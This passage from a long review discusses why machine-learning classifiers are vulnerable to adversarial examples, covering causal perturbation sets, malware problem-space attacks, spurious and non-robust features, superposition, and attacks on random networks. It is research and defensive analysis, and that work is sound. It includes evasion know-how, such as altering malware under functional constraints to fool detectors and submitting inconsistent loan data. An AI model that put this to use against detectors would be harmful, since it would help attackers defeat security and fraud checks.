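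They wanted to use the set to advise rejected applicants. The easiest change that gets an applicant approved leaves her at the decision boundary, where a slight drop in her working hours could reverse the approval. They prove that, under mild conditions, such advice can fail after an arbitrarily small change in her circumstances.

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) define a closely related set in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*. They recover a case's noise values, take all noise values within a fixed distance of them, and use the causal model to compute the features each one produces. When the noise is added in each equation and all features are continuous, this gives the same set, because adding Δ_i to an equation is the same as adding it to the noise. They also set the distance between values of a protected attribute,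 such as race, to zero, so the set around an applicant includes the features she would have had if her race had been different.

Training with a penalty based on this set had mixed results. On the Adult census data, a small perturbation could flip 5% of cases, compared with 4% after ordinary training, although the penalized classifier was much fairer. On synthetic data with nonlinear equations, the share fell from 41% to 24%, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 45%. Both definitions also assume that somebody knows the causal model.

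Using these sets for security has a more basic problem. Causal links hold between real incomes and real savings, but an applicant can type a false income into a form and leave the savings figure unchanged, so the equation doesn't limit what she can submit. It may still help the bank catch her. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, points out that an income at odds with someone's employment status or declared expenses can raise suspicion. The attack may succeed if nobody checks whether the features are consistent.

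Recent attacks on tabular data use constraints of this kind and can get them without a causal model. *CaFA* extracts denial constraints from data, which are rules that no pair of rows may break. One such rule might be that two people with the same postcode can't live in different states. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), CaFA first perturbs a row by a form of gradient descent, then uses a logic solver to check the result and repair it if it breaks a rule. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes another attack, CAA, which supports constraints on features and combines a gradient method with a slower search.

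A mined rule can show that a combination of values is implausible, but not whether changing income would change savings or the other way round. It may also record a coincidence in one dataset and so rule out an attack that would have worked.

### Side effects in software

Malware authors face real links between features, because their files have to run. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, where a program is a list of numbers, from the problem space, where it is a program. An attacker can compute the ideal list of numbers and still have no program that matches it. They propose that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state four constraints:

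- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can add, remove or edit.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do, which for malware includes its malicious function. Since no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, they define this by a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives steps such as removing unused code. One earlier attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but a check for unused permissions could strip them out.

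Satisfying these constraints also changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. Suppose he wants to add a certain system call to a program because it makes the detector more likely to classify the program as harmless. He must also give the call valid parameters and import the code it depends on. If x is the original feature vector and δ is the change he wanted, the finished program has features x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. These side effects can help or hurt the attack, because he didn't choose them for their effect on the classifier.

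In causal terms, η contains downstream effects of an intervention on the program, just as the rise of 2 in X2 was a downstream effect of raising X1. Here, though, nobody has the equations for those effects. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that the same piece of code can have different side effects in two different programs, and that it is generally infeasible to compute their effect on the classifier beforehand. The attacker has to transform the program, extract its features and look at the result. Defining a perturbation set as Ehyaei and colleagues do would require having the equations in advance.

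Two theorems relate real attacks to attacks in the feature space. A real attack exists only if a successful feature-space attack respects the constraints on features, so a defender who could rule out all such feature-space attacks would also rule out real ones. Conversely, if such a feature-space attack exists, so does a real one, provided the attacker can give the features any permitted values. Images meet this condition when the attacker can set each pixel independently, which is why a distance limit can describe what the attacker can do much better for images than for programs or loan applicants.

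A definition based on changes to individual pixels covers only an attacker who submits a file. Freiesleben imagines someone who prints adversarial digits on parcels because the postal service pays €5 for every parcel it sends to the wrong address. The print quality, the angle of the parcel and the camera all affect the image that reaches the classifier, so the attacker can't control each pixel.

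## Do classifiers fail because they rely on non-causal correlations?

The PDF detector failed because it relied on a spurious correlation, and several researchers think image classifiers fail for the same reason. They disagree about where the correlation comes from. In one explanation, it comes from a common effect of style and content, and in another, from a common cause of image and label. In a third, classifiers can fail without a spurious correlation, because inferring a cause from its effects can be unstable even for a model that uses only real effects of the label.

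### Correlation through a common effect

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang and colleagues derive the correlation between style S and label Y from their causal graph. Style is independent of content C in this graph, so style alone doesn't help predict the label. But the image X is a collider on the path S → X ← C → Y, so style and label can become correlated once we know the image.

Suppose C and S are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, with Y = C and X = C + S. Before we see X, learning that S = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at one half. If X = 1, exactly one of the coins came up 1, so S = 1 implies C = 0, and S = 0 implies C = 1. We can then infer the label Y from the style S, although S has no effect on Y.

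To find what an attack changes, they break down the relation between image and label by style:

P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

An attacker could change the first factor by altering the style, but people would notice such a drastic change. The paper concludes that imperceptible attacks work through the second factor, the link between style and label for a given image, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on this link.

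This argument fails when the image determines the content, because P(Y | X, s) then equals P(Y | X) and style adds no information about Y. For example, if C and S are binary and X = C + 2S, each combination of C and S gives a different X, so X determines C. Most benchmark photographs are closer to this case, since people can tell what they show. The collider explanation therefore works only if the images are ambiguous or the model fails to recover the content of clear ones. Real networks may well fail in this way, but the graph doesn't explain why.

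Even when X is ambiguous, a classifier that sees only X can't use the correlation. At X = 1 it can't observe the style S separately, so it can only guess. It could use the correlation if another part of the image revealed S. For example, a grey patch may be a grey object in bright light or a white object in shade, and the rest of the picture shows which. Using the lighting this way is good inference, but an attacker could still mislead the model by faking a shadow.

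### Correlation through a common cause

*CausalAdv* makes style independent of content, so its graph leaves out the most familiar spurious correlations, such as the one between sea turtles and blue water. Tang, Tao and Zhang blame such correlations in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. Their graph has the arrows X ← C → Y and X → Y, where C is now a confounder rather than the content. A robust model should learn only the effect of X on Y.

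A linear example shows what the confounder does to a model. Let

X := C + B and Y := X + 2C

where C and B are independent and each has variance 1. Raising X by 1 from outside raises Y by 1. In the data, though, a high X usually comes with a high C, and a regression of Y on X has a slope of 2. If an attacker raises X by 1, the fitted model raises its prediction by 2, and half of that response comes from the confounder. Tang and colleagues describe an attack as a search for the perturbation δ that makes this unjustified part as large as possible:

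maximise P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ))

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and the second term must stay the same as for the original image.

They call Y the prediction, but the formula makes sense only if Y is the label in the training data. A trained network computes its prediction from the image alone, so the prediction is the same whether someone set the image or merely observed it. The confounding must therefore be in the training data.

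They made a toy dataset in which geometric shapes determine the class and coloured blocks are merely correlated with it. PGD attacks on an ordinarily trained model mainly altered the colours. When they trained a model to ignore the confounder, the attacks could fool it only by altering the shapes. Gradient attacks will evidently exploit a confounder that a model has learned, but the researchers had built this one into the dataset. They suggest that local textures, small edges and faint shadows are confounders in real photographs, but they don't identify what causes both these patterns and the labels. A texture can also be useful to a classifier without being confounded. For example, fur texture in a photograph of a cat is an effect of the animal being a cat, which is what the label describes.

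### Inferring a cause from its effects

*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) starts from the fact that most classifiers predict causes from their effects, which is called anti-causal prediction. The paper writes X for causes and Y for effects, but here the label Y is the cause and the image X is the effect. Strictly, the cause of a handwritten digit is a state of the writer's brain, and the label 7 covers every state that amounts to an intention to write a 7. If some causes become more common, the mechanism that turns causes into images should stay the same, but we can't expect P(Y | X), which the classifier has to learn, to stay the same.

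A smooth mechanism can also have an unstable inverse. Suppose two causes, A and B, produce two measurements:

X1 := A + B and X2 := A + 1.01·B

A small change in either cause changes the measurements only slightly. But inferring B from the measurements requires the formula B = 100·(X2 − X1). If A and B are both 1, the measurements are 2 and 2.01. Lowering the second measurement by 0.01 reduces the inferred B from 1 to 0. Raising both by 0.01 leaves it at 1, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size, as with adversarial examples.

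No spurious correlation is involved here. Both measurements are effects of B, and the formula is exactly right for every case nobody has tampered with. Kilbertus and his co-authors assume there is no confounding. If image classifiers fail for this reason, removing spurious correlations from their training data won't be enough to protect them.

It is less clear that classifiers do fail for this reason. Kilbertus and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on known results about problems that are hard to invert. Some of these results, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, concern how long it takes to compute an answer, not how much a small change in the input changes the answer. Kilbertus and colleagues also concede that some inverses are well behaved, and that inferring a digit's label may be easy even if inferring the writer's brain state isn't.

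The only adversarial examples they knew of were for anti-causal tasks, with one exception that they attributed to the anti-causal part of a generative model. The attacks Freiesleben mentions on models that use salaries and ages are harder to fit into this pattern, because a salary may be a cause of the outcome the model predicts.

They propose searching through the possible causes, running the causal mechanism on each, and accepting one that reproduces the observed image. A program could classify a photograph of a cat by rendering many objects from every angle until one matched. They claim that nobody can fool this procedure if the mechanism is known exactly and the number of causes is finite. The claim also requires that causes with different labels never produce the same image, which follows from their assumption that each effect has a unique cause. The coin example violates that assumption,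 because a search at X = 1 would find a cause for either label.

Requiring an exact match would also be too strict in practice. Changing a single pixel could leave an image with no valid cause, so an attacker who couldn't make the program misclassify images could still make it reject them. If the program accepted near matches instead, the attacker could again cause some errors.

### Learning from mislabelled images

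The best-known experiment on what networks rely on comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

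It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ open to the attacker:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. To find out whether networks use such features, they did the following:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
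3. Relabel the image with the target class. A person now sees, say, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

Because the targets are random, what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its new label, much as a patient's condition is unrelated to the treatment they are assigned in a randomised trial. The new classifier therefore has to learn from the perturbations. In a second version, the original class determines the target, so the visible features consistently point to the wrong class.

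| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Visible features may account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets, since the perturbations can strengthen them slightly. Most of the accuracy must come from patterns that people don't notice but that also help classify clean images.

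One objection is that the second classifier merely copied the first, a process called distillation. In their reply to the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It could copy only the features that the first network uses, which is what they had claimed.

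*CausalAdv* cites the experiment as consistent with its explanation, but the result fits its graph poorly. In that graph, style is independent of the label, so a model that responded only to style could do no better than chance on clean images. If the graph is right, the new classifier's 63.3% accuracy means it had learned something about content.

The definition of a non-robust feature also refers only to a correlation and what small perturbations can do to it, not to causation. Fine fur texture, for example, could be non-robust and still be a real effect of the animal in the picture. Networks do use fragile features, but the experiment does not show whether those features are spurious. Tang and colleagues add that explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features is circular if such features can only be recognised using adversarial examples.

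### Attacks that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found attacks that fool a network without using features that help to classify clean images. He trained ten other networks for the same task and looked for a perturbed image x′ that would fool the target network f but none of the others, f_i:

minimise L(f, x′, target class) + the average of L(f_i, x′, correct class)

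He then repeated the experiment with mislabelled images, always using the next class in the list as the target. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean images given the correct label after training on the attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% |
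| Clean images given the next label in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on his adversarial images gave 75.9% of clean images the label that follows the correct one in the list. It had learned to recognise the visible objects but give them the wrong labels, because it learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing a network's other faults won't make it secure. They also said their own models had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible features when the targets were fixed by class. Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD depend on how he limited the attack. When he limited the change to each pixel, the visible features had more influence, as the 40.4% shows. When he limited the straight-line distance instead, the new network gave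 the correct label to 33.2% of clean images and the next label to 27.3%.

In another experiment, Nakkiran removed non-robust features from the data. Every image was all black or all white, apart from a little random noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when he trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of their labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels.

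The network had to use chance patterns in the pixel noise to fit those labels. These patterns existed only in that sample, though one could also call them non-causal correlations. They did not come from a common cause or from conditioning on a common effect, so a causal graph of the image-making process would not have revealed the problem.

### Features that help only one kind of training

A feature that helps a network learn from labels may be useless for other kinds of learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one picture as a match. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

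They used another of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions to make two sets of images, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each set, then measured how accurately a simple classifier could label clean images using what the networks had learned. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images, and took the lowest ratio across the four training methods, which included ordinary training with labels. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. For training with labels alone, the ratios calculated from Ilyas and colleagues' figures are 0.854 and 0.823. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

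Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features. This is a reasonable definition of a shortcut, but not a causal one. A network can fill in missing patches in a picture of a cat without using every pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs, and a pattern it doesn't use may still be an effect of the cat.

### Measuring how many attacks use shared features

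In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each kind of attack is. They first repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and got similar results. Training on ordinary attacks with random targets gave 62.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with 11.3% for attacks built by Nakkiran's method.

They then trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far each successful attack changed the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a peculiarity of the attacked network, which they call a bug. A score near 1 means the attack changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would.

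When the attacker could change each pixel by 3 levels out of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8, the limit Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. Bugs are therefore common among the weakest attacks, but at the usual limit almost every attack PGD finds exploits something the copies share.

Crawford and her co-authors take a shared weakness as a sign that the attack uses features of the data. But the copies also have the same architecture, which could explain the weakness they share. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) therefore look for the cause in how networks encode features.

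Changing the training method gives better evidence of two separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. With 3 levels per pixel, it reduced the share of attacks scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change per pixel needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method thus protected the network against bugs without making the features it used more robust.

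Crawford and colleagues also tested removing the non-robust features from the training data. If these features were the only problem and the removal worked, ordinary training on the modified images should produce a robust network. Under attacks that made changes of up to 3 levels, the resulting network classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. Most of the attacks that succeeded at 8 levels still used shared features, which suggests that the network had found fragile features in images meant to contain only robust ones.

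### Fragile features without an attacker

If non-robust features are spurious, relying on them should also cause errors when conditions change for ordinary reasons. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the mislabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks did better than chance on all five, reaching 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would get about 11%.

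They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. The ordinary network was more accurate on clean tissue slides, at 88.6% against 76.1%. On slides altered by changes such as blurring, added noise and different contrast, its accuracy fell to 24.9%, and the adversarially trained network's fell to 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks also did better on altered images in three of the other four datasets, but not on chest X-rays for pneumonia.

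These results show that the features are fragile, but not that they are non-causal. Blurring removes fine detail whether the disease produced it or the scanner did. Images from another hospital would be a better test, because a pattern produced by the first hospital's equipment should not predict the disease in the new images, while a real effect of the disease still should. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial corruptions and suggest using independently collected images.

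Fragile patterns can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network misclassified 2,140 photographs that the adversarially trained one classified correctly. Filtering out their fine detail led the ordinary network to classify 31.8% of them correctly.

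This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had selected images that the network got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and could only rise. Any change that disturbed borderline decisions would have corrected some of them. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the images from the misclassified group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed nearly the same size.

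They also transplanted the fine detail of misclassified images into images that both networks had classified correctly. If that detail were misleading on its own, the ordinary network should have made the same mistake on the new images. It made that mistake in only 0.17% of cases, hardly more than the 0.1% expected by chance with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they put the detail back into its original image, the network repeated the error 99.9% of the time. The detail's effect depended on the rest of the picture, so it makes little sense to ask whether the detail alone caused the mistake.

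## Can the cause lie in how the network encodes features?

In the explanations based on correlation, the cause of an attack lies in the data. The cause may instead lie in how the network stores what it has learned. A network might respond only to features that are real effects of the label and still be easy to fool, because it stores those features in a way that lets one interfere with another.

### More features than dimensions

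A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers who study the insides of networks often treat a feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of possible activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored the idea of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them. This overlap can do little harm when most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

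Let feature i have the value a_i and a direction v_i of length 1. The activations are h = Σ a_i v_i, and the network reads feature j by projecting h onto v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the others.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in two dimensions. The features' directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5, and no feature can have a negative value. Suppose a feature counts as present when its readout is above 0.7.

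| Values of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readout of 1 | Readout of 2 | Readout of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network reads it perfectly and treats the negative readouts of the other features as zero, so they cause no errors. An attacker can hide feature 1 without changing it by adding a little of both other features, which lowers the readout of feature 1 below 0.7. Adding a little of feature 2 alone isn't enough. If each feature had its own dimension, the readout of feature 1 would have stayed at 1.

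Each push can be much smaller when the attacker has more features to push. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can change any feature by at most 0.05. Changing the target directly moves its readout by up to 0.05, while changing all the others moves it by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Overlap alone doesn't make every kind of readout vulnerable. In the 120-degree case, the difference between two readouts is always 1.5 times the difference between the features, so a classifier that picked the largest readout would never be wrong. It would be vulnerable with a less even arrangement, such as one that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use as an example:

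v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (0, 1), v_3 = (1, −1)/√2

For example, an input might have values 0.5, 0.6 and 0, with the largest value determining the correct class. The readouts of classes 1 and 2 are 0.5 and 0.6, so the classifier correctly picks class 2. Raising the third value to 0.1 changes these readouts to about 0.57 and 0.53, so the classifier wrongly picks class 1. The activations are now identical to those of an input with values 0.57, 0.53 and 0, for which class 1 would be correct, so they lack the information needed to tell the two inputs apart.

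### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. The first of their four lines of evidence is theoretical. They list six known facts about attacks, including that perturbations look like noise and that they transfer between networks, and explain each as a result of superposition. Because they knew the facts beforehand, these explanations are weaker evidence than their experiments.

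The second line of evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Researchers trained 30 such models, varying how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the models packed more of them into each dimension and were more vulnerable to small changes that raised the reconstruction error. With attacks computed directly from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. A gradient attack showed the same general trend, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs. *Toy Models of Superposition* had already reported that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

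This is causal evidence because the experimenters intervened and measured the effect, as in a drug trial. They couldn't set superposition directly, so they set the sparsity of the features, meaning how often each is absent, and relied on that to change superposition. Gorton and Lewis call sparsity an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Sparsity doesn't quite qualify, because it also changes the inputs on which they measured vulnerability. They acknowledge this and argue that the resulting bias should work against their result, since an attack has fewer active units to exploit when fewer features are present. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't measure the bias.

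For their third line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis trained the toy models on attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models represented fewer features. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. They conclude that robustness also controls superposition. In a structural causal model, however, they intervened on the training procedure, which determines the weights, and the weights determine both robustness and superposition. Adversarial training could therefore change both without either causing the other. Some of the trained models were also more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

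The fourth line of evidence uses ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody knows how to set superposition in such a network or measure it directly. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which is expected if those networks contain less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD attacks activated about 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images, compared with 1.02 times for images altered by the one-step attack.

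Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason why adversarial training would lower the reconstruction error. But the training might simplify the activations in some other way, such as by removing fine variation that the autoencoder reproduces poorly. Shi and colleagues likewise object that nobody has tested this substitute measure for confounding.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but got a different answer with a different measure. They counted how many features a layer effectively uses, based on how evenly activity is spread across the dictionary. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this count. It did so on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%, but on simple two-class tasks it raised the count to as much as twice its original value. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the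 count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks were more likely to gain features.

If the count is reliable, these results show that robust networks don't always represent fewer features. Interference could still be a cause, because a network could represent more features but arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. Bereska and colleagues describe their count as a proxy and make no causal claims.

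### Predicting the attack from the encoding

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly, by limiting the number of dimensions. In their artificial task, each input value is a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each of k classes. They can recompute the correct label after any change to the input, so they don't have to assume that a small perturbation doesn't change it, as researchers do with photographs.

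Let W be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the direction along which the network reads class c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of class b over class a by

(w_b − w_a) · Wδ

For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_b − w_a). The attack should therefore change the evidence for a third class whenever that class's direction overlaps with w_b − w_a. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity to Wᵀ(w_b − w_a) of 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. A perfect match would score 1, and random directions scored 0.

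For a linear network, the formula is just the gradient of the lead, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree with or without superposition. Their match is therefore weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

The experiments that changed the encoding are better evidence. When the network had one dimension per class, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label. In another test, the researchers forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

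Fewer dimensions might also make a network fragile just by making it less capable. To separate the two effects, they varied the number of classes at two widths and measured robust accuracy:

| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

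Accuracy falls along each row even though the width is constant, so a lack of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Nor can the added difficulty of having more classes, because the network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions kept 11.1%. Crowding explains both comparisons, although the table shows that width has some effect of its own.

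The same account explains when attacks transfer. Rotating a network's whole arrangement of features leaves the overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. When the training data contained independent pieces of evidence, networks trained from different starting points learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the evidence came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when the correlations linked all the classes in a ring. The researchers changed the data rather than the arrangements directly, but the arrangements did become more alike as transfer increased.

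They then tested image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the effect predicted from the overlaps with the actual effect on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In the largest test, on Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes of small photographs, it fell from 0.52 with 40 dimensions to 0.33 with 200. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a network that computes ten scores from two numbers can't change each score independently.

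The success rate of the attacks hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a weak attack of 2 levels per pixel was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest, although accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity isn't what makes the networks vulnerable. Removing most of the overlap between classes in the final layer therefore did almost nothing to protect them. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't control, could still be responsible. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. On photographs, their results are better evidence about what form attacks take than about why they succeed.

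### Networks that have learned nothing

Small perturbations can also succeed against an untrained network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves this for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The theorem covers networks with weights drawn from a normal distribution, a fixed number of layers, and layers whose width doesn't grow much from one to the next. The function applied after each layer must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The network assigns each input to one of two classes according to the sign of its output.

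For any fixed input of d values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the network's answer with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. If most of the values are not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the step is about 1/388 of the input's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

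The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. Showing that one straight step is enough takes further work.

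A random network is no more accurate than chance, but if it gives different answers for two nearly identical photographs of the same thing, one of the answers is wrong. Spurious correlations can't be the cause, because the network hasn't learned any. The theorem isn't evidence for superposition either, because its proof is about gradients and doesn't involve features. Earlier papers had proved similar results for random networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

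The theorem doesn't establish how much of this vulnerability survives training. Training changes the weights, and adversarial training can change them in ways that make attacks harder. Random weights also can't easily explain why attacks transfer, because two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients. Szegedy and colleagues found that many attacks transferred even between networks trained on separate data, so those attacks must depend on something both networks had learned.

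### Telling the explanations apart

The encoding account and the correlation account can both explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data may arrange their features in the same way, or they may learn the same fragile correlations. Both accounts can also explain the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on mislabelled attacks. Gorton and Lewis attribute its result to perturbations that contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another.

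A better test would hold the data constant and change the encoding. Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's fragility as independent of how any particular network stores it. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that doesn't. If giving the features more room made attacks fail while the network still used the same features, the encoding would have been the cause.

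The reverse test would remove fragile correlations from the data and leave the network's features overlapping as much as before. The artificial task with independent evidence comes close to this. Every input value counts towards its class by definition, so there is no spurious correlation to exploit, yet attacks still succeed. In the opposite case, the two-feature spam filter has a separate input for each feature, so the features don't overlap, but spammers still defeat it by adding business wording. Either fragile correlations or overlapping features are therefore enough on their own to make a model vulnerable.

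The accounts also differ on why robustness lowers accuracy. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that robust models will perform worse because they have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. If this is why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, the drop in accuracy should shrink as layers get wider. Extra width should help much less if the networks lose accuracy because they stop using fragile but informative patterns.

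Both faults may be present in the same network. Correlations in the training data influence which features a network learns and how it arranges them, and that arrangement influences which small changes alter its answer. Either cleaning the data or widening the layers could then make the same attack fail, so a researcher who tried only one might wrongly conclude that it had removed the only cause.

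## How can one find the features that made an attack succeed?

An analyst investigating a single attack wants to know which of the attacker's changes made the attack succeed. The analyst usually has to take the model as it is and can't change it by cleaning its training data or widening its layers.

### Changed features and features that mattered

An analyst who still has the original input can compare it with the attacked one to list every changed feature. Some of the changes may be side effects, like the extra code a malware author has to import, and some may even have worked against the attacker. To find out which changes mattered, the analyst has to test them by restoring the original values. Without the original input, the analyst can only remove features (ablation), for instance by blacking out pixels. This is a cruder test, because black may be as far from the original value as the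 attacker's value was.

Restoring features one at a time can also fail. Suppose a detector gives a malicious program a score of 5 and blocks anything that scores 4 or more. The attacker adds libraries A and B, each of which lowers the score by 3, and a piece of text C, which raises it by 1.

| Changes put back | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow |
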